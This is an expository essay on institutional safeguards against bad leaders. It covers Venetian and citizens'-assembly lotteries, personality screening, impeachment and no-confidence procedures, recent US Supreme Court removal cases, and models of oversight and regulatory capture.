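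The rules also changed what bribery could achieve. Under majority voting, someone who buys just over half the voters is sure to win. In Venice, a briber would have needed about 77 percent of the council to be 90 percent sure of winning. But bribing a minority became more useful. A candidate who controls 40 percent of the voters loses a two-way majority vote, but in Venice would have had a one-in-three chance of winning. Whether the lottery is an improvement depends on whether one rich briber is a greater danger than several poorer ones.

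Mowbray and Gollmann also calculated the faction size that would be best for its members if a winning Doge divided a fixed reward among his supporters. Under majority voting, the best size is just over half, since each additional member only reduces the others' share. Under the Venetian rules it was 357 out of 480, about three-quarters, so a sensible faction leader would have tried to recruit rivals.

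No election of a Doge ever stalled, and the system lasted more than five centuries. The procedure may not deserve all the credit, because Venice also limited what a Doge could do and made him pay state expenses from his own pocket, which made the office less worth fighting over. The office passed from father to son six times before 1268 and never afterwards. Mowbray and Gollmann attribute the change mainly to an earlier reform that stopped Doges from appointing a co-regent.

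One drawback of the procedure was that a candidate whom most of the council opposed could win by luck. And although the lottery prevented one faction from taking over, it did nothing for people outside the oligarchy. Of the 75 Doges elected this way, 70 came from families that already had a seat on the Great Council in 1297. The lottery could also be manipulated. At first an oligarch drew the balls. From 1328 the job went to the first boy a particular official saw after praying at St Mark's on election day. A faction could have trained a boy and sent him to the right spot.

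Ten rounds were also more than necessary, since Mowbray and Gollmann describe a seven-round version with almost identical probabilities. They suspect that the length was "security theatre", a ritual in which the oligarchs showed each other that they took the choice seriously and would obey the winner. This may have been very useful in a region where rival families sometimes fought civil wars over such choices, but its value is hard to measure.

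### Selection by lot today

Venice used lotteries to pick electors, but lotteries can also fill seats directly, as they do in citizens' assemblies. In these assemblies, ordinary people meet to hear evidence, discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Two in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random, then draw the panel from those who volunteer. Volunteers are not typical of the population (graduates, for example, accept more often), so organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education. Quotas make volunteers' chances of selection unequal. Suppose eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for a panel of four, and half the seats must go to non-graduates. Both non-graduates are certain to get a place, while each graduate has a one in four chance.

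The fairest lottery is obvious when quotas cover only one characteristic, but not when they cover six or seven that overlap, and the methods organisers used could be very unfair to some volunteers. One method, which *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) calls LEGACY, filled the panel one person at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to make the quotas unreachable later. It usually found a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of being selected.

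Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, works out the chances first and draws the panel afterwards:

1. It starts with a small collection of panels that meet the quotas, and finds the lottery over these panels that gives the least fortunate volunteer the best possible chance.
2. It searches for another valid panel that would improve this lottery the most, adds it to the collection and recalculates.
3. When no further panel would help, the lottery is provably the fairest one. Among lotteries with the same lowest chance, it prefers the one with the best second-lowest chance, and so on.
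4. It draws one panel from the lottery.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEGACY and LEXIMIN on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so an equal chance for everyone would have been 6.4 percent. LEGACY gave at least one volunteer no more than a 0.03 percent chance, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6 percent. In the median assembly, 46 percent of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than the lowest chance anyone had under LEXIMIN.

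The public cannot easily check a calculation like this, which matters because the lottery is meant to prevent manipulation. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) propose that organisers prepare a list of equally likely panels and pick one in a draw that people can watch. No algorithm can correct for differences that the quotas leave out. A post on the blog Equality by Lot, *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), complains that the pool of volunteers is usually very unrepresentative and that the quotas only supposedly compensate for this. People who give up several weekends to discuss policy probably differ from their neighbours in ways that age and education do not capture.

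Selection by lot also gives up trying to find people who are good at the job. *Venice and Why Sortition is Not Enough* (2018), from the same blog, cites the objection Xenophon attributed to Socrates, that nobody would choose a ship's pilot by lot, so rulers shouldn't be chosen that way either. Members of an assembly can reply that they have time to question experts and only need to judge what they hear, but the head of an agency can't, because they have to act quickly and alone.

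Choosing people by lottery also sacrifices accountability. Procaccia, in *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, likens an assembly to a legislature whose members have agreed never to seek another term. He considers this a strength because they owe nothing to parties or outside interests. But because they cannot seek re-election, they are not accountable to the public at all on Fearon's definition. This is tolerable when each member has one vote among a hundred and the panel soon disbands, but it would be reckless for a single office with wide powers, where one unlucky draw could do great damage. Lotteries seem better suited to choosing some members of an appointing body, as in Venice, because nobody can arrange in advance for their friends to be drawn.

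### Screening for dangerous traits

A lottery does have one attraction for powerful offices. People with dangerous personalities would hold them no more often than chance dictates, whereas open competition may favour the ruthless. Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, make this point in passing, but their main proposal is to test candidates. They are concerned with four overlapping traits:

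- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for personal advantage, with indifference to morality.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a strong need for admiration.
- Psychopathy: callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt.
- Sadism: pleasure in other people's suffering.

Most people have some of these traits to a small degree. Althaus and Baumann mean people with very high levels of at least some of them, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They argue that such people want power more than others do, may be better at getting it, and can cause enormous harm once they have it. They concede that the evidence linking leaders' traits to large-scale harm is fairly weak. Biographers look harder for cruelty in leaders who caused disasters, and political instability or an extreme ideology might explain both the leader's rise and the disaster.

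Existing tests are not designed to find the most feared candidates. The best-known measure of psychopathy, Robert Hare's checklist, combines two groups of characteristics. The first covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the second covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and unrealistic goals. Impulsive people get into trouble, so courts and clinics see them often. A cruel, manipulative person with good self-control has no reason to see a therapist, may never commit a crime that anyone discovers, and is better equipped to reach high office.

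Psychologists disagree about whether there are four separate traits to measure. Tests of Machiavellianism and psychopathy overlap so much that they may capture nearly the same thing. Morten Moshagen and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the dark traits share a common core, much as different mental abilities share a general factor of intelligence. This core centres on a willingness to harm others for one's own benefit. Testing for it might be more useful for screening than four separate scores, but the test would still usually be a questionnaire, and candidates for high office have a strong incentive to lie on it.

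### What a positive test would mean

Even a good test would be wrong about most of the people it flagged if the trait were rare. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80 percent, so that it flags 80 of every 100 people with the trait, and a specificity of 95 percent, so that it clears 95 of every 100 people without it. Among 10,000 candidates, the results would be:

| | If 1% have the trait | If 5% have the trait |
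| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates with the trait | 100 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 495 | 475 |
| Chance that a flagged candidate has the trait | 14% | 46% |
| Candidates with the trait whom the test misses | 20 | 100 |

In the first column, 80 of the 575 flagged candidates have the trait, so about six out of seven don't. Nobody knows which column better matches people who seek high office. If Althaus and Baumann are right that people with the trait are drawn to power, the trait is more common among these candidates than in the general population, and a larger share of those flagged will have it.

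Whether the false alarms matter depends on what happens to the people flagged. If an employer has 10,000 suitable candidates for a few posts and quietly drops everyone the test flags, it loses fewer than 6 percent of them, and the share with the trait among those left falls from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. That may be worth doing for a very dangerous office. But a false alarm can end a career if the result becomes public, or decide an election if there are only two serious candidates for president.

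A flag could also be a reason to investigate further. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, 72 percent of candidates who failed both would have the trait, even in the first column. But a person who can charm one interviewer can probably charm another, so the errors would likely be related.

### Faking, prediction, stigma and abuse

The arithmetic assumes that dangerous candidates are as easy to detect as the people psychologists used to develop the test. If dangerous candidates fake well enough to reduce the sensitivity from 80 to 20 percent, the test misses 80 of the 100 candidates in the first column who have the trait. Only 4 percent of the candidates it flags in that column have the trait, so it would mostly penalize honest people who gave awkward answers.

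Althaus and Baumann therefore want measures that candidates can't easily manipulate. One option is to ask former colleagues, although a skilled manipulator may have deceived or bribed them. Another is a questionnaire that makes people choose between equally flattering statements, so that they can't claim every virtue. This makes faking harder, but a candidate can still guess which virtue the employer prefers. Brain scans might reveal pleasure or indifference at the sight of others in pain, but Althaus and Baumann think this would need substantial scientific progress. Measures that are harder to fake tend to be noisier, so an easily faked questionnaire may predict an individual's behaviour better than they do.

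AI could in principle assess candidates from years of speeches, messages and decisions, which are harder to fake than answers in an hour-long interview. No one has publicly shown that such a system works on candidates for high office. It would also be hard to train, because most of the available examples are people with a diagnosis. Althaus and Baumann point out that a brain-scan predictor trained on diagnosed psychopaths will be biased towards people like them, who differ from psychopaths who have avoided detection. A model that reads text would have the same problem. Candidates can also use AI to rehearse their answers and polish their public statements.

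Even a perfect measure of personality would not show what a person will do in office, because courts, colleagues and the prospect of losing power restrain cruel people as well as kind ones. Screening therefore probably matters most where those restraints are weakest, which fits Jones and Olken's finding that individual leaders affected economic growth mainly in autocracies. However, autocrats are also the leaders least likely to agree to be tested.

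Screening may also be unfair to people who have the trait being screened for but have never harmed anyone. Personality is partly inherited, and a person labelled a psychopath will struggle to shake that off. Althaus and Baumann reply that employers already select for intelligence, which is also partly inherited, and that governments accept intrusive checks when the stakes are high. For a top-secret security clearance, US investigators may interview an applicant's former spouses and neighbours and review psychiatric records. This is a reasonable defence of confidential checks on appointed officials, but a weaker one of excluding candidates from elections, because voters are entitled to choose someone a psychologist distrusts.

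The most serious objection is that a government could use the test to brand its opponents as dangerous. Soviet psychiatrists did something similar when they diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", an illness whose supposed symptoms included a desire to reform society. Whoever chooses the test, the scorers and the cutoff shares in the power of appointment, so a leader would have the same reasons to capture the testing body as PiS had to capture a judicial council. Independent testers, published methods and a right of appeal would reduce the danger. So would a rule that a flag can start an investigation but cannot exclude anyone by itself, since accusers would then have to produce evidence of what the candidate has done.

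## Removing leaders, and protecting officials from removal by them

Some bad leaders will get past any appointment rule or screening test, so a country needs ways to remove them. Leaders can also remove other people, including officials whose job is to investigate or restrain them. A constitution therefore has to allow a bad leader to be dismissed without letting that leader dismiss every honest official.

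### Ways to remove a leader

The rules vary by country, so the table gives one example of each procedure.

| Procedure | Who starts it | What it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled election | Nobody, because the law sets the date | A rival wins more votes |
| Term limit (US president) | Nobody, because it applies automatically | No vote; nobody can win the office more than twice |
| Recall (governor of California) | Voters, with signatures equal to 12% of the last vote for the office | A majority of those voting |
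| Ordinary vote of no confidence (France) | A tenth of the National Assembly | A majority of all members |
| Constructive vote of no confidence (Germany) | A quarter of the Bundestag, the lower house | A majority of all members for a named successor |
| Impeachment (US president) | A majority of the House of Representatives | Two-thirds of the senators present |
| Removal for incapacity (US president) | The vice president and a majority of the heads of executive departments | Two-thirds of both houses, if the president objects |

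Elections let all voters take part in removing a leader, and nobody has to accuse the leader of wrongdoing. Their main weakness is that they happen only every few years, and even then a leader who controls the courts, the broadcasters or the officials who count the votes may not lose. Term limits remove leaders however popular or entrenched they are. But they also remove good leaders, and leaders in their last term no longer have the incentive of re-election. Term limits also need someone to enforce them. In El Salvador, legislators allied with President Nayib Bukele replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber in 2021, and the new judges let him run for a second consecutive term. In July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits by 57 votes to 3.

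A recall lets voters remove an official before the term ends. California's voters removed Governor Gray Davis this way in 2003. Voters there decide whether to remove the governor and, separately, choose a replacement, who needs only more votes than any other candidate. A governor with 49 percent support can therefore lose the office to someone with 30 percent. Signing a recall petition can also be dangerous. When Venezuelans petitioned for a recall of President Hugo Chávez, a legislator allied with him published the signers' names, and some of them lost government jobs. In 2016 the electoral authorities suspended a recall petition against Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro.

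A parliament can usually dismiss a government for any reason. This makes the vote of no confidence fast, but it rarely succeeds against a government whose own party holds the majority. When it does succeed, the members who voted together may agree on nothing else. In December 2024 the French left and far right, which could not have governed together, brought down Prime Minister Michel Barnier after three months in office, with 331 votes of the 288 needed. Companies can have the same problem, as when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and he was back within days.

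Germany's constitution prevents this. During the Weimar Republic, parties on the extreme left and right could bring down a government without agreeing on a replacement, so Article 67 of the Basic Law allows the Bundestag to dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor. At least 48 hours must pass between the motion and the vote, which gives members time to think and the chancellor time to win some of them back. The Bundestag has voted on such a motion twice. In 1982 it replaced Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl. In 1972 Willy Brandt survived because his challenger got 247 of the 249 votes he needed, and it later emerged that East Germany's secret police had paid at least one opposition member to withhold his vote. As with Venice's supermajorities, bribing a few voters can change the result when the count is close.

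The drawback of Article 67 is that a chancellor who has lost the majority can stay in office while the opposition disagrees about a successor. Article 68 can end this deadlock by letting a chancellor who loses a confidence vote request a new election, as Olaf Scholz did in December 2024. Only the chancellor can call that vote, so Article 68 can't be used against a chancellor who wants to stay.

Impeachment, unlike a vote of no confidence, requires an accusation. The US Constitution lists the grounds as treason, bribery and "other high Crimes and Misdemeanors". The House has impeached three presidents (Andrew Johnson, Bill Clinton and, twice, Donald Trump), and the Senate has convicted none of them. In Trump's second trial, in 2021, 57 senators voted to convict, including seven Republicans, but conviction required 67. When the two parties hold similar numbers of Senate seats, a president is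 safe from conviction as long as most of his own party's senators stay loyal.

Removal becomes too easy when the grounds for it are vague and party loyalty is weak. Peru's constitution lets Congress declare the presidency vacant because of "permanent moral incapacity", which it does not define. Congress removed three presidents on this ground between 2020 and 2025. In effect, 87 of its 130 members can dismiss a president for being unpopular, which the voters who directly elected the president may not have expected.

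Section 4 of the US Twenty-fifth Amendment deals with presidents who cannot do the job, whether or not they have done anything wrong:

1. The vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments declare in writing that the president is unable to carry out the duties of the office. The vice president immediately becomes acting president.
2. The president can take the powers back by declaring that no inability exists.
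3. The vice president and department heads then have four days to repeat their declaration.
4. If they do, Congress has 21 days to decide. Unless two-thirds of both houses side with the vice president, the president returns to work.

Nobody has used Section 4 of the 25th Amendment. In January 2021, after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, the House asked Vice President Mike Pence to use it, and he refused. Section 4 suits a president in a coma much better than one who resists. The department heads owe their jobs to the president, who can dismiss them if he hears of the plan in time. Congress can by law name another body to take their place, but it has never done so. A contested case needs two-thirds of both the House and the Senate, which makes it harder than impeachment. The threshold is deliberately high because the people who start the process might otherwise use it to take over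 the government.

### South Korea, December 2024 to April 2025

South Korea had to use several of these safeguards in quick succession. The opposition held 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition of paralysing the government. A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's.

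| Date | Decision | Votes | Needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 December 2024 | Assembly demands an end to martial law | 190 for, none against | 151 |
| 7 December | First motion to impeach Yoon | Only 195 members vote | 200 |
| 14 December | Second motion to impeach Yoon | 204 for, 85 against | 200 |
| 27 December | Assembly impeaches the acting president, Han Duck-soo | 192 for | 151, as the speaker ruled |
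| 4 April 2025 | Constitutional Court removes Yoon | 8 of 8 judges | 6 |

Under South Korea's constitution, a majority of all members of the National Assembly can require the president to end martial law. Police blocked the gates, so some members climbed over the fence to reach the chamber, and soldiers broke into the building. The Assembly voted to end martial law at about one in the morning, and Yoon agreed some three and a half hours later.

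Impeachment required two-thirds of the members, so at least eight from Yoon's own People Power Party had to support it. The ballot was secret, but most of his party boycotted the first vote, so everyone could see which of its members took part, and only three did. A week later the party attended, and at least 12 of its members voted for impeachment. Yoon's powers passed at once to the prime minister, Han. A US president keeps all his powers while the Senate tries him. Immediate suspension limits the damage a dangerous president can do, but it also punishes a president before any verdict. In 2004 President Roh Moo-hyun lost his powers for two months before the court threw out the case against him.

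The Constitutional Court should have had nine judges but had only six. Removal takes six votes, so a single dissenter could have restored Yoon to power. Han, the acting president, refused to appoint the three judges the Assembly had chosen until the parties agreed on them. The Assembly impeached him, partly for this, and his replacement appointed two of the three. The court reinstated Han in March. An acting president could therefore influence the trial of the president he was standing in for by leaving seats on the court empty.

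Yoon told the court that he had only wanted to warn the country about an opposition that abused its majority by repeatedly impeaching officials and cutting his budget. The judges accepted that he might have felt this strongly, but held that a political dispute was not a national emergency and that he had broken the constitution by using troops to obstruct the Assembly. Acting presidents governed for more than five months, from Yoon's suspension until his elected successor, Lee Jae-myung, took office on 4 June 2025.

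South Korea's institutions worked, but only narrowly, because the legal procedure depended on informal restraint. The court credited the speed of the first vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. If the troops had cleared the chamber, there might have been no vote that night.

### When protection from dismissal helps

A leader who can't be removed quickly may try to remove officials who constrain them. For-cause protection guards against this by allowing an official to be dismissed only for listed reasons, such as neglect or misconduct. But it can also keep an official who is mediocre or pursues private aims in office for years.

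Maskin and Tirole worked out in 2004 when the benefit is greater than this cost. In a simple version of their model, an official chooses between two policies. Voters favour one of them because they think it is more likely to be right, but only the official knows which one is. A public-spirited official wants the right policy, while the other kind wants the wrong one. Voters must decide whether to re-elect the official before they learn how the policy turned out. An official who faces re-election will pander, choosing the popular policy against his own judgement, if

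δ × (legacy + perks) > legacy.

Here "legacy" is the satisfaction of carrying out the policy he prefers, "perks" are the other benefits of office, and δ discounts the future, as in Ferejohn's model. The left side is the value of a second term, in which he no longer has to please anyone. The right side is what he gives up by pandering now.

Suppose that the popular policy is right 60 percent of the time and that 70 of every 100 officials are public-spirited. The chance of the right policy is then:

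| | First term | Second term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected official | 70% | 70% |
| Removable official who panders | 60% | 70% |
| Removable official who does not pander | 70% | 74% |

Pandering wastes the good officials' knowledge. It also prevents voters from identifying the bad ones, because everyone chooses the same policy. When officials do not pander, an unpopular choice is some evidence of bad motives, so replacing officials who make unpopular choices improves the second term. Removable officials are therefore best if they care more about the policy than about keeping the job. If they care more about the job, protection is better in this example, but only because the public is often wrong. If the popular policy were right 80 percent of the time, even a panderer would outperform a protected official.

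Maskin and Tirole conclude that protecting officials from removal makes most sense when the public knows little about the right decision, when finding out is hard, and when results take a long time to appear. Technical decisions often fit this description. Maskin and Tirole also think that protected officials should have less discretion than elected ones, since voters can't correct them at the next election. Protection can also help minorities, because an official who needs a majority's votes may sacrifice a minority's interests to win them.

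An official whom a president can dismiss will pander to the president rather than to the public. This pressure may be stronger than the pressure of an election, since the president can see at once whether the official obeyed and doesn't have to wait until the end of the term to dismiss them. Policy may be better if the president is well informed and public-spirited, but much worse if the president wants to reward friends and punish enemies.

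### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, to resist this pressure. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. The 1914 law that created the FTC allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a conservative commissioner. Congress gave dozens of other agencies a similar structure.

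In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of any of the listed failings. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but the Supreme Court kept her out of office while it considered the case. On 29 June 2026 it ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that the FTC's for-cause protection violates the separation of powers, and overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* recounts how later decisions had already narrowed that precedent.

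Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion treats the executive branch as a chain of delegation. He quotes James Madison, who told Congress in 1789 that the lowest officers should depend on the president, and the president "on the community". He argues that if officials can use the president's power against his wishes, the chain breaks and voters can't tell whom to blame, which was Alexander Hamilton's objection to putting several people in charge of the executive. Roberts adds that agencies independent of the president are still subject to politics, because Congress tends to gain influence over them instead. He also sees no natural limit to Slaughter's position. If Congress may protect any official whenever this seems reasonable, it could put the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department beyond the president's control.

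Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replies that accountability to the president is valuable but "not an unalloyed good". She argues that stability and impartial administration are constitutional values too, and that officials who serve at a president's pleasure may become flatterers. In her view, presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC. They chose its chair, influenced its budget and could remove commissioners who neglected their work, and its priorities changed from one administration to the next. At-will dismissal also makes the other safeguards easy to evade. The limit of three commissioners per party means little if a president can dismiss everyone from the other party. When the court ruled, the FTC had only two commissioners left, both Republicans.

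The two sides also disagree about what the 1789 debate settled. The majority reads it as establishing that the president holds the removal power and that Congress cannot limit it. Sotomayor argues that the House decided only whether the president had the power, and never considered whether Congress could limit it. She would leave that choice to Congress and the president, whom voters can hold accountable if they get it wrong.

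Roberts is right that divided responsibility makes leaders harder to judge. But his argument depends on voters controlling the president, and their control is weak. They get one vote on everything a president does, and a president in a second term cannot run again. Making every commissioner answer to the president improves accountability to the public only to the extent that the public can hold the president to account. Sotomayor's position also has a weakness, because voters have even less control over a protected commissioner who uses the office badly without committing misconduct.

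Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but points out that the president now controls all the powers Congress gave these agencies, which include making rules and deciding disputes as well as enforcing the law. He asks whether Congress would have delegated so much had it known this would happen, and wants the courts to return legislative powers to Congress and judicial powers to the courts. Sotomayor doubts that Congress can take its powers back, since a president can veto a bill that tries to do so.

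### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the justices protected Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. Her term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025, a housing official appointed by Trump publicly accused her of claiming two homes at once as her main residence to get better loan terms in 2021, before she joined the board. Five days later, Trump announced he was dismissing her for cause. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history. PBS's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports that Cook denies the allegations.

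The law lets a president remove a governor "for cause" but does not define cause. The government argued that courts could not review the president's reasons and that, even if they could, any concern about a governor's conduct, ability or fitness was enough. Cook argued that cause meant poor performance in office or ineligibility for it, so nothing she had done before taking office could count. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a majority of the Supreme Court rejected both positions. Courts can review a dismissal, and cause must meet a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Otherwise a president could use any past mistake as a pretext, and governors would know this when they voted on interest rates. In Maskin and Tirole's terms, protection this easy to get around would not stop governors from pandering.

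The justices ruled for Cook because Trump had given her no proper chance to answer. Before dismissing her, he had to explain the evidence, offer her a way to respond and set a deadline. The response could be entirely in writing. The justices did not decide whether he had sufficient cause.

The vote was five to four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), and only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. They justified the different treatment by arguing that the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of two national banks that the early Congresses created and made largely independent of the president. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

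Protecting a central bank makes practical sense because interest-rate decisions are technical, their effects take a long time to appear, and a president may want low rates before an election even if they cause inflation later. Maskin and Tirole favour protection under similar conditions. But nuclear safety is also technical, and a lapse may stay hidden for years. Sotomayor asks why the principle should stop at monetary policy, and the majority's historical argument does more to explain where it drew the line than to justify it.

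The practical effects also differ. Cook keeps her seat while the lower courts establish the facts, whereas Slaughter was out of office for most of her lawsuit. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, died before he won, and his heirs received only back pay. Officials who have been removed can no longer use their office to restrain a president, so staying in office during a lawsuit may matter as much as winning it.

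A week after the rulings, the Congressional Research Service described the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the rule that presidents may dismiss senior executive officers at will. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump has also dismissed Democrats from agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products. The majority left open whether Congress may still protect judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court, and said nothing definite about lower-ranking officers and civil servants.

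Those civil servants can appeal against dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members could be dismissed only for cause. Trump dismissed one of them, Cathy Harris, and in an earlier case the justices let him keep her out of office during her lawsuit. The board mostly decides disputes, so it might still qualify for an exception. If it does not, civil servants who refuse a president's improper order will have to appeal to people the same president can dismiss.

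## Keeping overseers from being captured

A civil servant who refuses an improper order needs an honest body to appeal to, and voters need honest auditors and investigators to learn what a leader has done. Leaders and outside interests can bribe, threaten or replace these overseers. How well overseers resist depends partly on where they get their information and partly on how much they lose by being honest.

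### Police patrols and fire alarms

An overseer can look for misconduct or wait for someone to report it. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared routine inspection to a police patrol and complaint-driven oversight to a fire alarm. On a patrol, an auditor or legislative committee examines a sample of an agency's decisions, whether or not anyone has complained. A legislature sets up fire alarms by giving other people the means to notice misconduct and object to it, such as access to documents, a right to sue or a hotline.

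Scholars had accused the US Congress of neglecting oversight because it did so little patrolling. McCubbins and Schwartz defended it, arguing that its members sensibly prefer alarms. Complainants do most of the searching at their own expense, and members earn gratitude by helping them, whereas a patrol spends much of its time on decisions that bother nobody. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, suggests that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than earlier scholars had recognised.

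Patrols can find misconduct that has no obvious victim, such as a slightly inflated bill that every taxpayer helps to pay. But unless software can check everything, they cover only a sample. If auditors examine a random 5 percent of a ministry's contracts, they have a 5 percent chance of examining the contract of an official who rigs only one, and a 64 percent chance of examining at least one from an official who rigs twenty. Patrols are therefore better at catching repeated misconduct than single acts, even though a single act may do more damage.

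An alarm can expose a single act anywhere, provided that the act harms someone who notices and dares to complain. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call the people who raise alarms "sentinels" and explain how their interests distort what the overseer hears. Students complain to a professor when an assistant marks them too low, but never when the assistant marks them too high. Likewise, a firm will protest if it wrongly loses a licence but not if it wrongly gets one, so an official who wants to avoid complaints can approve everything. Sentinels with extreme views may also complain about so many trivial matters that the overseer stops listening.

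Alarms often come late. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) mention the House committee inquiry that followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion, which killed eleven workers. They also note that committees can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents. A committee led by the president's own party has little to gain from answering an alarm that embarrasses him.

A leader's political opponents will raise that alarm gladly, but they also have a reason to make things up. Cameron and Gordon conclude that a challenger's accusations can be very informative if voters can check them with almost no effort. If voters can't, the leader calls the accusations fake and voters often ignore them. The public therefore still needs auditors or journalists it trusts.

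### How to tell that an overseer is captured

Accusations of capture are much more common than proof of it. Many go back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in a 1971 article that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Firms have more reason than consumers to organise and lobby, because each firm has far more at stake in a regulation than each consumer does. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although it became the standard reference for the idea. A later assessment in ProMarket lists "as a rule" first among the article's weaknesses, because it overstates his case.

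Stigler also advised researchers to infer a regulation's true purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss object that every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. For example, one economist noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to a US limit on cotton dust in factories once they complied with it. He concluded that they valued the limit as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss answer that the limit may have lasted because US laws are hard to change, or because the public supported it.

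To prove capture under the strict definition, a critic needs evidence that the industry meant to turn policy away from the public interest and did enough to plausibly cause much of the change. The critic also has to say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that evidence or argument could prove the claim wrong.

Hardly any case meets this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the US board that once controlled entry into the airline business comes closest, but they find the evidence of the industry's intent and influence weak. In 2011 a member of the commission that regulates US telecommunications left to join Comcast, one of the companies it regulates, after a series of decisions that suited the industry. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible here but unproven.

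The same standard applies when the suspected captor is a leader. If a watchdog reports nothing against a president, the president may have captured it, or there may be nothing to report. A critic would have to show that the watchdog ignored evidence it would normally have pursued, and that the president caused this. That standard is fair for judging an accusation, but a captured overseer may do years of harm before anyone can meet it, so people designing an institution have to work out in advance when capturing the overseer would benefit the captor.

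### The price of an honest report

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working paper behind an influential 1986 article, analyses an organisation with three levels. A principal employs an agent to do some work and a supervisor to report how well the agent does it. The principal might be a legislature, the agent a minister and the supervisor an auditor.

If the agent has no way to reward the supervisor secretly, the principal can pay the supervisor a fixed salary. The supervisor then reports what he sees, because he has nothing to gain by lying. But since his salary doesn't depend on what he reports, even a small favour from the agent, not necessarily money, can persuade him to keep quiet. Tirole cites research on French state organisations in which foremen covered for their workers and had less trouble in the workshop in return. He adds that defence contractors hire officials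 they have dealt with and can always claim to have hired them for their talent.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, worked out what it costs to prevent such deals. Their overseer is a regulatory agency that can hide evidence about a firm but cannot forge it. The same reasoning applies to an auditor who finds evidence against an official. Suppose the official gains D if the evidence stays hidden. D is then the most he will pay for silence. The overseer receives less than this, because a bribe exposes both of them to prosecution, and a favour such as a lavish dinner is worth less to the guest than it costs the host. If a share k of the bribe's value reaches the overseer, the best possible offer is worth kD to him. He reports honestly only if

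value of reporting − value of staying silent ≥ kD.

In the table, the sums are invented.

| Official with something to hide | D | kD if k = 0.5 | kD if k = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Village head who inflated the bill for a road | $10,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Minister who sold a contract | $1 million | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Head of government who would lose office | $100 million | $50 million | $10 million |

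The hope of promotion may be enough to keep an auditor who earns $150,000 a year honest about the village head. When k is 0.5, staying silent about the minister is worth more than three years' salary to the auditor, and staying silent about the head of government is worth more than three hundred years' salary. Strict rules on gifts and later employment reduce k, but so much is at stake in the most powerful offices that even a very wasteful bribe is tempting.

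Fear of discovery also gives an overseer a reason to report. Suppose an auditor who hides evidence has a 20 percent chance of being found out later and losing a career worth $1 million to him. Silence then costs him $200,000 on average. If k is 0.5, that is enough to keep him honest when D is below $400,000, but not enough to protect the public from the minister in the table.

A leader who can dismiss the overseer may not need to offer a bribe. If the overseer would lose a job worth $500,000 to him by reporting the leader, the reward for honesty must make up for that loss as well as for any bribe he turns down. Threats also use few of the leader's resources, because he never has to carry them out if the overseer obeys.

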